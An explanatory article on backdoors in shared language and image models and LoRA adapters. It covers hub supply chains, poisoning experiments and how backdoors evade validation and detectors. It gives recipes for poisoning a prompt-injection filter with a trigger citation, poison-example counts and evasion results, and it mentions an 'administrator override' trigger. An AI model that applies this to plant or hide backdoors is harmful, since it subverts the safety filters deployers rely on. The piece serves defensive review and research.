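# Backdoors in shared AI models and LoRA adapters: how they pass review and what registries can do

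## How models and adapters are shared, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has built into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a topic or a mark on a picture. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. Some researchers call a backdoor a Trojan.

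Backdoors concern anyone who runs a model that somebody else trained. Training a large language model is expensive, so most organisations that want their own start from a model on a public hub, a site where anyone can publish. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub. Many users then add a LoRA adapter, a small file that customises the model for a task or style. Models and adapters consist mostly of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell by looking at the weights how the model will respond to a given input.

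### How a LoRA adapter works

Inside a language model, most of the computation consists of multiplying by large tables of numbers, the weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of a new task, changes all of these matrices and produces a new file as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original matrices frozen and training only a compact correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the corrected matrix is

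W' = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the adapter, and it is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins to change it. In use, the software also multiplies BA by a scaling factor α/r, where α is a constant that the adapter's author chooses.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in mid-sized language models, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions then took up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

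A small file can still have a large effect, because the product BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix that can alter every entry of W. The low rank limits only how varied the changes are, since they must all be combinations of 16 underlying patterns. In practice, even fewer patterns can be enough to learn a task. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288.

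### From author to deployment

Suppose a developer trains an adapter that makes an open model better at summarising medical notes, and saves it with PEFT, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, PEFT saves the adapter's weights, a configuration file and a README. The configuration file has fields for the base model (the full model the adapter applies to) and that model's exact version, but neither field is needed to load the adapter. In Hugging Face's example, the version field is empty.

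The developer then uploads the files to the hub. Each upload creates a commit, a recorded state of the repository with its own identifier. Hugging Face's *Sharing* explains how to load a specific commit instead of the newest one. The hub scans every file for malware at each commit, as Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes. The developer writes the whole README, which becomes the model card, the public page describing the adapter, its training data and its test results.

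A hospital's software team finds the adapter, tries it and likes it. After running its usual tests, the team copies the adapter into an internal registry, the hospital's own catalogue of approved model versions. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, recommends the same discipline for an internal registry as for a public release. It also recommends that anyone releasing an adapter document the exact base model, its revision and the chat template.

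Next the team merges the adapter into the base model by computing W + BA once and storing the result. The merged model runs somewhat faster, and the team can add several adapters together in the same way without further training. But the merged file is an ordinary full model with no separate adapter, and Hugging Face warns that nobody can switch the adapter off or unmerge it from that file. Someone who has the original base model can subtract W to recover the total change, but if two adapters were merged, the subtraction gives only their sum.

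Finally the team quantises the merged model, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Quantised models are usually stored in GGUF format, which Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes as a single file holding both the model's metadata and its weights. The file that the hospital deploys now has a different format, size and name from the one the developer published, and a different hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). A byte-for-byte check can't link the two files, so the hospital can trace its file back to the developer's only if people recorded each step.

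### What a repository holds

Full models need more files than adapters, and several of these files affect behaviour without containing weights. The list below combines the typical repository described in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a real upload in Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, and the adapter and GGUF formats.

| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| README.md | The model card, with metadata such as the declared base model |
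| config.json, generation_config.json | The model's dimensions and its default settings for producing text |
| tokenizer.json and related files | Rules for cutting text into tokens, the units the model processes |
| chat_template.jinja | A small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives |
| model-00001-of-000NN.safetensors and so on | The weights of a full model, split into parts, with an index file |
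| adapter_model.safetensors | The matrices A and B of an adapter |
| adapter_config.json | The adapter's rank, scaling constant, target layers and, usually, base model |
| A .gguf file | A whole model with its metadata, often quantised |
| Python files | Optional custom code for running the model |

A reviewer who examines only the weights can miss a change that matters. For example, raising the scaling constant in adapter_config.json strengthens the adapter's effect without changing the weights file. The chat template is another possible hiding place because it processes every conversation. Repositories also contain files that aren't needed to run the model. Terax's *testmodel*, an adapter repository on the hub, contains a 1.06-gigabyte adapter, a full set of tokenizer files and a leftover training settings file in pickle, an older format that can carry executable code.

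### A formal definition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces the output y when it receives the input x, and T for the trigger. Then

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) if it does not

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour, which the model's users know and have tested, and pᵗ is the target behaviour, which the attacker wants. Both are probability distributions over outputs, so the target can be a fixed sentence or a tendency, such as writing insecure code.

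"Contains" is meant broadly here. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on fine-tuning, lists triggers that range from single tokens to long text templates, themes and cues in another language. It concludes that a trigger is better understood as a kind of conditional pattern than as one string of characters. A search for suspicious words would miss many of these triggers.

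Researchers usually measure how well a backdoor serves the attacker with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A standard validation test measures only clean accuracy.

### BadNets and the model supply chain

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought the idea of a backdoor into modern machine learning, using image classifiers. In its set-up, a user gets a neural network from a trainer, who either works under contract or publishes a model that the user downloads and adapts. The user does not fully trust the trainer and accepts the network only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a chosen threshold. A malicious trainer must therefore deliver a network that reaches the threshold without having seen the validation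 set.

Gu and colleagues trained backdoored networks that were about as accurate on clean images as normal ones. On handwritten digits, the normal network misclassified 0.50% of clean images and the backdoored one 0.48%, but the backdoored network mislabelled more than 99% of images that carried the trigger. On American traffic signs, the normal network's average accuracy was 90.0%. A network with a yellow square as its trigger reached 89.3% on clean images, and it labelled 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified their photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

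Gu and colleagues then imitated a user who downloads the American network and retrains it for Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a comparison network retrained from one without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, while the comparison network scored 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The 25% drop that the abstract of *BadNets* mentions comes from a version that they had deliberately strengthened, which also lowered accuracy on clean images. The retraining was also fairly limited, since it replaced the last layers of the network and left the earlier ones, which contained the neurons that responded to the trigger, unchanged.

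Gu and colleagues already treated this as a supply-chain problem. They examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then one of the most popular collections of ready-made networks, which hosted 39 models. Twenty-two of the description pages linked from it listed no hash, so users had nothing to check the download against. For one well-known model, the listed hash did not match the file, probably because its author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. None of the 24 comments on the page mentioned the mismatch. Conversion scripts made the Zoo's models usable in at least six other software frameworks. Gu and colleagues recommended that repositories require digital signatures, which show who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

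### Backdoors, malware and flaws that nobody planted

News reports often use "malicious model" for quite different problems, and a check that works for one of them can be useless for another.

Malware is an ordinary harmful program stored in or alongside a model file. The classic way to deliver it is the pickle format, long the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle is a list of instructions that the computer carries out while loading the file. An attacker can add instructions that run other programs, so the harm happens before anyone has asked the model a question. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes two defences on the hub: an antivirus scan, and a list of the outside functions that a pickle calls on, with suspicious ones highlighted. Hugging Face cautions that this is not foolproof. The newer safetensors format avoids the problem by storing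 weights as plain data.

A backdoor in the weights is made of the same kind of numbers as every other model, with no such program involved. It causes harm when the model runs and the trigger appears. A backdoored adapter in safetensors format can correctly pass a malware scan because it contains no malware, so the scanner's "safe" label doesn't rule out a backdoor.

Models also misbehave without any attacker. Image classifiers make mistakes on slightly altered pictures, and Gu and colleagues compare these mistakes to bugs in non-malicious models. Language models pick up biases from their training text. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests generally, without a trigger. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift, and in their tests, training on only benign examples caused it in some models.

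It can be hard to tell a backdoor from an unplanned flaw by behaviour alone. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, imagine an adapter that answers general questions well but smears certain election candidates whenever a user names them. A model could also acquire such a bias from lopsided training data without anyone intending it. Tests can establish that the behaviour depends on the name, but determining whether somebody planted it requires records of who trained the adapter and on what data.

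### Two senses of persistence

Security researchers say that a backdoor "persists" in two situations that call for different remedies. In the first, someone fine-tunes the model again, perhaps to make it safer, and the backdoor still works afterwards. The Swedish traffic signs were an early example. For language models, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, in which backdoors withstood several standard kinds of safety training. A defender can measure this sort of persistence only by testing the model with the trigger before and after the training, which requires knowing the trigger.

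The other situation arises when a hub deletes a harmful adapter but merged models, quantised versions and private copies that contain it remain in use. The defender then has to find the copies, and the training method is irrelevant. Metadata on public hubs helps to some extent. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a field in which a publisher names the base model or models, and the hub classifies the relationship as an adapter, a merge, a quantised version or a fine-tune. Hugging Face also suggests publishing quantised versions in a separate repository, linked through the same field. However, these links depend on publishers filling in the field, and a copy on a hospital's own server appears in no public list. Merging and quantisation also change the weights, so not every copy carries the backdoor at full strength, and each one needs its own test.

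### What the attacker and the defender can see

Attackers differ in what they can access. Li and colleagues distinguish those who slip examples into someone else's training data, those who edit a model's weights directly, those who publish a poisoned adapter for others to download, and those who can only submit data to a company's fine-tuning service. The publisher of a poisoned adapter has the strongest position in one respect, because they control the training and know both the trigger and the target behaviour. But they cannot make anyone download the file or type the trigger, and they do not know which private tests a user will run.

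The attacker's main practical difficulty is getting strangers to download the file, and Liu and colleagues argue that adapters make this much easier. Few people would choose an unknown person's full model over one from an established developer, but an adapter is quick to download and offers a skill or a fictional character that the user wants. In May 2025 they counted 1,909 shared adapters for one popular base model, Llama-2-7b, and 96% of them were LoRA adapters. Their argument depends on how many people run adapters from publishers they know nothing about, which this count does not measure.

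Among defenders, a hub operator sees the uploaded files and the account that uploaded them, but usually not the training data. The reviewer at an internal registry sees the same files, but also has a private test set and time to compare the adapter with earlier versions, and can refuse an adapter whose author will not document it. The team that runs the deployed model sees real prompts and answers, and might notice a backdoor when it is triggered. Liu and colleagues point out that there is often no such team when people run models on their own computers.

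These defenders normally don't know the trigger and have no realistic chance of guessing it. The vocabulary of a modern language model often exceeds 32,000 tokens, so a trigger only five tokens long could be any of more than 10²² sequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore design their detection method for a defender who has only the model's files, without the trigger, a description of the target behaviour or any prompts known to activate it.

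## A poisoned LoRA adapter that passes its validation test

A backdoored language-model adapter can keep its accuracy on clean inputs, as the traffic-sign networks in *BadNets* did. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained dozens of adapters, most of them poisoned, to classify the prompts that users send to an application as "injection" or "benign". A prompt injection is text written to make a language model ignore its developer's instructions. An application can run such a classifier in front of its main model and block any prompt labeled an injection.

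The main experiments used rank-16 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The 546 training prompts and 116 test prompts came from a public dataset, and 60 of the test prompts were injections. To poison an adapter, Lelle added copies of some injection prompts to the training data, with the trigger in front and the label changed to "benign". The trigger was a short citation of a section in RFC 8472, one of the numbered documents (Requests for Comments) that define internet standards.

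A developer who downloads such an adapter gets a working filter, but anyone who knows the trigger can get past it by putting the citation in front of a malicious prompt.

### How many poisoned examples it took

The adapter trained with no poisoned examples classified 111 of the 116 test prompts correctly, a clean accuracy of 95.7%. The adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples, about 4.4% of the enlarged training set, also got 111 right. But when Lelle put the trigger in front of the 60 test injections, this adapter labelled all of them benign. With ten poisoned examples, the attack succeeded on one of the 60 injections (1.7%), the same as with the clean adapter.

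Lelle then trained three adapters for each count from 15 to 24 examples, each with a different random seed. Average attack success was 31% at 15 and 16 examples, 39% at 17, 46% at 18 and 56% at 19. It reached 73% at 20 and 79% at 21, fell to 69% at 22, and rose to 92% at 23 and 94% at 24. The dip at 22 is probably chance, since the three adapters trained at that count differed widely. Lelle attributes the differences between seeds to which injection prompts happened to be copied. However, the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes. Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, with no downward trend.

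The next table shows the results by adapter rank and base model. Each row is an average over three adapters, except the rank-16 row for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which comes from one.

| Base model | Rank | Poisoned examples | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 25 | 52.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 25 | 100% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 25 | 100% | 95.4% |
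| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 5 | 25.6% | 97.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 10 | 85.0% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 15 | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 25 | 70.6% | 94.8% |

Halving the rank roughly halved attack success without hurting performance on the ordinary task. Lelle kept the constant α at 16 at every rank, so the scaling factor α/r was 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rank, although the larger scaling factor would more likely have strengthened the rank-8 backdoor than weakened it.

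The larger Qwen model needed fewer poisoned examples than the smaller one. On Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the outcome depended heavily on the seed, with one adapter at about 30% and the other two far higher. Llama is also the only model on which poisoning seems to have reduced accuracy, since clean Llama adapters averaged 98.0%. The difference is about four test prompts, and a reviewer would notice it only by training a clean adapter on the same base model for comparison.

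### Why the validation test misses the backdoor

Suppose that a share p of ordinary prompts contains the trigger, and that a reviewer tests the adapter on n prompts drawn independently from ordinary traffic. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the test includes the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. With 116 prompts, the chance is about 0.01%. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need roughly three million prompts (3/p, where p is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger). An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt, so the test provides very little evidence of how the filter will perform against them.

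Even if the trigger appeared in the test, the reviewer would probably overlook it. One test prompt accounts for 0.86 percentage points of accuracy, and the clean adapter already gets five prompts wrong, so a sixth error would look like an ordinary mistake.

If poisoning slightly lowered accuracy, that would be just as hard to see. A score of 111 out of 116 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 90% to 98%. In Lelle's first series of adapters, one trained on five poisoned examples scored highest, at 97.4%, with two more prompts right than the clean adapter. Reliably detecting a drop from 95.7% to 94.7% would take about 7,000 test prompts for each adapter, if each was tested on its own sample. A larger test would help only if the backdoor lowered accuracy, and Lelle found no sign that it did on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

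The backdoor would have been much easier to find in the training data. A reviewer with the data could search for obvious injections labeled "benign" and find 25 that all begin with the same citation. But reviewers of a downloaded adapter usually don't have its training data.

### What the adapters learned as their trigger

An adapter that an attacker trains with one phrase may also respond to many others. Lelle tested this by putting 42 phrases in front of the test injections. Some cited other RFCs, some cited other technical or legal authorities, and some were unrelated.

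The Qwen 1.5B adapters responded mainly to "RFC" followed by a number. Lelle had expected them to learn a more general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. With 50 poisoned examples, new RFC citations with section numbers triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, while citations of ISO, OWASP, CWE and NIST documents in the same form did so only 17% of the time. RFC citations without a section number still worked 90% of the time.

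This generalisation appeared only as the backdoor grew stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked on 53% of injections and new RFC citations worked on 26%. With 25 examples, these rates rose to 100% and 92%. Lelle calls the effect token-level generalisation, although the match was looser than a single token. Writing the whole trigger in lower case or capitals made no difference to the adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples.

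The Llama adapters learned something different from the same training data. The table compares them with a Qwen adapter, each trained with 25 poisoned examples. The Llama column gives the range for the two adapters with strong backdoors.

| Phrase in front of the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
| Other RFC citations with a section | 92% | 21–26% |
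| RFC citations without a section | 81% | 22–27% |
| Other technical authorities with a section | 20% | 43–48% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |

The trigger happened to begin with the word "per", and Lelle found that the Llama adapters were responding to it. On the two strong adapters, phrases beginning with "per" worked 84–90% of the time, compared with 6–10% for other phrases. Even a nonsense phrase that began with "perfunctory" worked at least 85% of the time, because Llama's tokenizer splits off "per" as its own token. That one phrase accounts for most of the 19–22% in the last row. The capitalised "PER" worked at most 8% of the time.

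Lelle can't yet explain why the two model families came to respond to different parts of the same phrase. Possible reasons include their tokenizers and how common each word was in their original training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that backdoored language models can respond to inexact versions of a trigger.

A broad trigger is somewhat easier to hit by accident. Only injections can reveal it, because a harmless prompt with the trigger still gets the correct label. If one injection in 1,000 began with "per", Lelle's 60 test injections would include at least one about 6% of the time, and a set of 3,000 would include one 95% of the time. A reviewer would be unlikely to hit the Qwen adapter's trigger by accident, since very few injections begin by citing an internet standard.

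Lelle also trained Qwen 1.5B adapters with a different trigger, a longer sentence claiming that an administrator had authorised an override. Twenty-five poisoned examples gave an average attack success of 79%. The backdoor still worked when the verb or the code at the end of the sentence was changed, but capital letters weakened it. Nothing other than that sentence and its variants triggered it more than about 3% of the time. The breadth of a backdoor therefore depends on both the trigger and the base model, and a defender knows only the base model.

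### Testing with a battery of phrases

Because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger, a defender can sometimes find one by trying similar phrases. Lelle built a detector on this idea. It takes a list of m phrases, puts each phrase in front of every test injection, and records the share rₚ that the adapter then labels benign. Two numbers summarise the result:

mean attack rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

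outlier gap = (largest rₚ) − (mean attack rate)

The gap is large when one phrase works far better than the rest, and the mean is large when many phrases work. Both were close to zero for the clean adapter. For an adapter trained on 20 poisoned examples, the best phrase worked 53% of the time and the mean was 9%, a gap of 44 points. For one trained on 25, the best phrase always worked and the mean rose to 30%. The test takes little compute, since trying 21 phrases with 60 injections requires only 1,260 one-word answers.

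Lelle tried the detector on four clean adapters and the 30 poisoned ones with 15 to 24 examples. Lelle measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. With the full list of 21 phrases, which included the trigger, both numbers had an AUC of 1. Removing the trigger from the list made no difference, because five other RFC citations remained.

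When Lelle removed those too, the AUC fell to 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the mean. At a threshold that flagged no clean adapters, the gap caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the mean caught 26. All the missed adapters were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable to begin with. The stronger backdoors were still detectable because they responded weakly to other technical citations.

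Detection was worst for the administrator trigger. Once Lelle removed every phrase resembling it, the gaps for the three poisoned adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean adapter's gap was 0.029, so the gap could not separate poisoned from clean. The mean did a little better, flagging two of the three, with the other right at the threshold. Even a seemingly thorough list, with RFC citations, security standards and claims of authority, would have missed this backdoor or barely caught it.

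Lelle also set each threshold at the highest score among only four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above all four and raising a false alarm. This appears to have happened with a clean adapter from the administrator experiment, which had a gap of 0.031 on a longer list of phrases, above the threshold of 0.025 for the list without the exact trigger. With 60 injections, a gap of 0.025 amounts to only one or two changed answers.

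The same thresholds correctly classified every adapter Lelle tried on the other base models, but only one adapter per model was clean. A separate score computed from the weights alone transferred less well.

The detector also benefits from a very simple task with only two possible answers. Only one kind of error helps an attacker, so the defender knows what to count. A model that writes code or gives advice could misbehave in many ways, and a defender would first have to decide which changes in its answers were suspicious. For a narrow classifier like this one, a registry could reasonably require such a test, using phrases that vary in their opening words as well as their subject. Passing the test would rule out only backdoors that respond to something in those phrases.

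### Does LoRA resist backdoors?

Some theoretical work seems to conflict with this. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning.

Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), which measures how much a small training step on the input x also changes the model's output for x′. Write h(x) for the list of numbers that enters a given layer when the model reads x. The layer's contribution to the kernel is then

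full fine-tuning: h(x)ᵀ h(x′)

LoRA: h(x)ᵀ AᵀA h(x′)

where A is the adapter matrix with r rows. Because A has so few rows, AᵀA keeps at most r directions of h and discards the rest. With the usual random starting values, it also shrinks the directions it keeps to about a third of their weight.

To install a backdoor, training has to change the model's answer to a prompt only when the trigger is present. Liang and colleagues reason that LoRA is less vulnerable to this because it has fewer independent directions in which to make that distinction. But they conclude that its simpler update makes LoRA more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, where an attacker flips labels at random just to make the model worse.

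The proofs assume an infinitely wide network whose kernel stays fixed during training. They compare two training methods but don't predict how many poisoned examples either can withstand.

Experiments with BERT-large, an older language model, supported the prediction. Liang and colleagues poisoned between 0.1% and 0.45% of the training examples. On some tasks, LoRA models were up to 30% more accurate on triggered sentences than fully fine-tuned ones. Raising the rank weakened this resistance. LoRA's advantage also varied widely across four other kinds of backdoor attack. When triggers were based on writing style, LoRA models kept 85.5% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for fully fine-tuned models. When triggers were placed in the instructions, both fell to little better than chance.

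The advantage was much smaller on a more recent model with more poison. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on data that was 2% poisoned, using three kinds of backdoor that switch off the model's refusals. Attacks succeeded 87–93% of the time with full fine-tuning and 85–89% with LoRA. The reported percentages fit a test of 99 prompts, in which case the two methods differed by only six, four and two prompts on the three backdoors.

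These findings are consistent with Lelle's. Liang and colleagues claim that LoRA is harder to backdoor than full fine-tuning. Lelle shows that 25 poisoned examples can backdoor a LoRA adapter, but trained no fully fine-tuned models, so those experiments can't test the claim. In both studies, a lower rank weakened the backdoor. Lelle's results at very low doses also agree with the BERT experiments. At 0.45%, the highest poisoning rate in those experiments, Lelle's training set would have contained two or three poisoned examples, and three had no effect on Qwen 1.5B.

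LoRA's resistance to poisoning could help an organisation that trains its own adapter on data from many sources, where an attacker may control only a small part of the data. Liang and colleagues recommend using the lowest rank that still works for the task. The resistance gives little protection to someone who downloads a malicious adapter, because its publisher can add as many poisoned examples as the backdoor needs and test the result before release.

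The trigger also had a weaker effect on a LoRA model in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), changing its behaviour by 60 points, compared with 100 for a fully fine-tuned model. But LoRA's resistance to new training can also protect a backdoor that is already there. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that further training with LoRA removes such a backdoor less well than full fine-tuning does.

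### The same problem in image adapters

LoRA adapters are also popular for image generators, where they add a style, a character or an object. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built backdoored adapters for Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image models. In their main example, the prompt "a photo of a car" produces a car, but "a photo of a cool car" produces a cat or another object the attacker chose.

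Training an adapter on poisoned examples worked for Lelle but failed on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it produced the attacker's image only 5.4% of the time even though 30% of the training data was poisoned. Lyu and colleagues explain that "cool car" has nearly the same meaning as "car" for the model, and a low-rank update struggles to give such similar phrases completely different results. Liang and colleagues describe a similar limitation. The method may have been enough for Lelle because the RFC citation looks nothing like an ordinary prompt.

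Lyu and colleagues soon overcame this limitation with a training method called MasqLoRA, which raised attack success to 99.8%. A reviewer who asked for cars would still see good pictures of cars, because images from ordinary prompts matched their descriptions almost as well as a clean adapter's. The poisoned adapter's similarity score was 31.4, compared with 32.4 for the clean one.

Lyu and colleagues also suggest that reviewers measure the similarity the model assigns to "car" and "cool car", with and without the adapter. A harmless adapter changes the similarity slightly, while their poisoned one made it drop sharply. The reviewer still has to choose the right pair of phrases, so this check has the same weakness as Lelle's list.

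*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) avoids the choice by trying every token in the image model's vocabulary and measuring how strongly the adapter reacts to each. A scan takes a few seconds. The method flagged all 240 MasqLoRA adapters in their test and 96.6% of 840 backdoored adapters overall. Tokens close to the trigger often set off the backdoor too, much as other RFC citations did for Lelle.

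The scan also flagged 11% of 840 popular adapters that Liu and Zhang treated as harmless. If one adapter in 1,000 on a public hub had a backdoor, fewer than one in 100 flagged adapters would be malicious. A hub couldn't delete flagged adapters on that basis, but it could test them further, because the scan also lists the most suspicious tokens. For 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, the top five tokens included at least part of the real trigger.

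## What a file comparison shows when an adapter is updated

A publisher can replace an adapter after a registry has approved it, so a reviewer has to judge updates as well as first releases. Suppose an organisation runs a prompt-injection filter like Lelle's, a rank-16 adapter for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The publisher uploads a new version with the message "Retrained, fewer false alarms". The upload changes the weight file, the configuration file and the model card.

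Programmers usually review an update by reading a diff, a list of the lines that differ between the old and new files. That works for the configuration and the model card, but the weights must be compared in other ways.

### Hashes and file sizes

The hub keeps repositories in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. Weights files are too large for Git and aren't readable text, so the hub stores them elsewhere, as Hugging Face's *Xet* explains. Git holds only a small pointer file for each. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer contains the large file's SHA-256 hash, its size, and a second hash for finding it in Xet, the hub's current storage system.

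In the example, the reviewer sees a new hash and an unchanged size of about 161 megabytes. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, so the hash doesn't show how much changed. The size is slightly more informative. Doubling the rank would have roughly doubled the size, so the new adapter probably has the same rank and changes the same layers as the old one. If the hash had stayed the same, the reviewer would know the weights were identical and could concentrate on the other files.

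Xet also divides each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores only the new ones. The older system, Git LFS, stored the whole file again after any change. The filter has roughly 2,500 chunks, and retraining would replace nearly all of them. But the number of new chunks does not reliably indicate how much behaviour has changed, because one altered chunk can change a model's answers and an adapter can behave exactly as before even when every chunk is new.

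### Comparing the weights

A reviewer who loads both versions might start by subtracting the old A from the new A and the old B from the new B. This can be badly misleading, because an adapter affects the model only through the product BA, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out. For any invertible matrix R with r rows and r columns,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. Here is a small example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix and R = [1 1; 1 2].

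| | Old file | New file |
|---|---|---|
| B | [1 2; 0 1] | [3 5; 1 2] |
| A | [3 1; 1 0] | [5 2; −2 −1] |
| BA | [5 1; 1 0] | [5 1; 1 0] |

All eight stored numbers are different, but the two adapters make the same change to the model.

A better comparison subtracts the complete updates, including the scaling factor:

D = (α′/r′)B′A′ − (α/r)BA

where the marks ′ denote the new version. Dividing the size of D by the size of the old update gives a relative change, which is zero in the example. "Size" here means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

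The software doesn't have to compute the full products, which are large. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard procedures, QR decomposition and singular value decomposition, to turn A and B into a list of at most r patterns. Each pattern has a strength, a direction in the layer's input and a direction in its output. Two files that hold the same update produce the same list, except that the signs of the directions can flip and patterns of equal strength can have different directions. The method also works on D, because D is a product of two thin matrices.

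Han and colleagues tested how well weights alone identify adapters trained for the same task. Ranking adapters by the similarity of their raw weights scored 36 out of 100 on average, and W2T scored 66. Some of that gain may come from the neural network that W2T trains on top of the patterns. Raw weights did better than W2T on adapters for maths problems.

Even the right comparison can't separate a harmful update from honest retraining, because both change almost every number. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, trained adapters for one task from five random starting points. The B matrices were similar, but the A matrices were not, even by a measure that ignores the choice of R. When they used the same starting point for different tasks, the A matrices were similar. If A has hardly changed, a reviewer can therefore probably infer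 where training started, but little about what the new version was trained to do.

Lelle's results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen show how small the effect of poisoning can be by comparison. Lelle measured how much the size of the update varied across the 196 matrices that each adapter changes. In units of 10⁻⁵, four clean adapters with different random seeds ranged from 5.78 to 6.32, and 19 poisoned ones ranged from 5.73 to 6.42. Changing the seed alone moved the figure by up to 0.64, while changing the number of poisoned examples with the seed fixed moved it by at most 0.27. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the same measure did separate poisoned from clean adapters, so a reviewer can't assume that a weight test that works on one base model will work on another.

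### Settings, templates and the model card

The configuration is a short text file. In the example, its diff shows a newer PEFT version number and several added lines set to "null" or "false". These changes are normal. According to Hugging Face, the file gains entries as PEFT gains options, and most entries aren't needed to load an adapter.

PEFT uses a default for any missing setting, so deleting a line can change how an adapter behaves. The default for α is currently 8, so deleting the line that sets the filter's α to 16 would halve its update. Reviewers should therefore compare the settings that apply once defaults are filled in.

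Some edits should block approval until the publisher explains them and the reviewer repeats the tests. The table draws on Hugging Face's LoRA documentation.

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| A different base model | The adapter runs on another model, which may have its own backdoor |
| A higher α, for all layers or for some | Strengthens the update without changing the weights file |
| Rank-stabilised scaling switched on | Changes the scaling factor from α/r to α/√r, four times as much at rank 16 |
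| More target modules | The adapter changes more of the model |
| Entries in `modules_to_save` | The adapter includes complete layers, with no low-rank limit |
| Entries in `trainable_token_indices` | The adapter includes new representations of particular tokens |
| Entries in `alora_invocation_tokens` | The adapter acts only from a chosen sequence of tokens onward |
| Entries in `layer_replication` | The model runs some of its layers more than once |
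| `bias` set to "all" or "lora_only" | Training also changed constants in the model, so switching the adapter off doesn't restore the original behaviour |

The base model's name is the most important field to check. The standard loading command reads this field, fetches that model and applies the adapter to it, as Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes. Editing this one line can therefore replace billions of weights without changing the adapter's own hash. An organisation can avoid this by loading its approved base model first and then attaching the adapter.

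Most of these settings have ordinary uses. For example, `alora_invocation_tokens` lets an application reuse the base model's work on the earlier part of a conversation. But it also makes the adapter's behaviour depend on a particular token sequence, much as a trigger does. The configuration lists the sequence as token numbers, so a reviewer can convert them to text and test the model with and without that text.

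A new tokenizer or chat template should also block approval, because adapter updates rarely need either. In a November 2026 case on Hugging Face, the template changed days after the upload.

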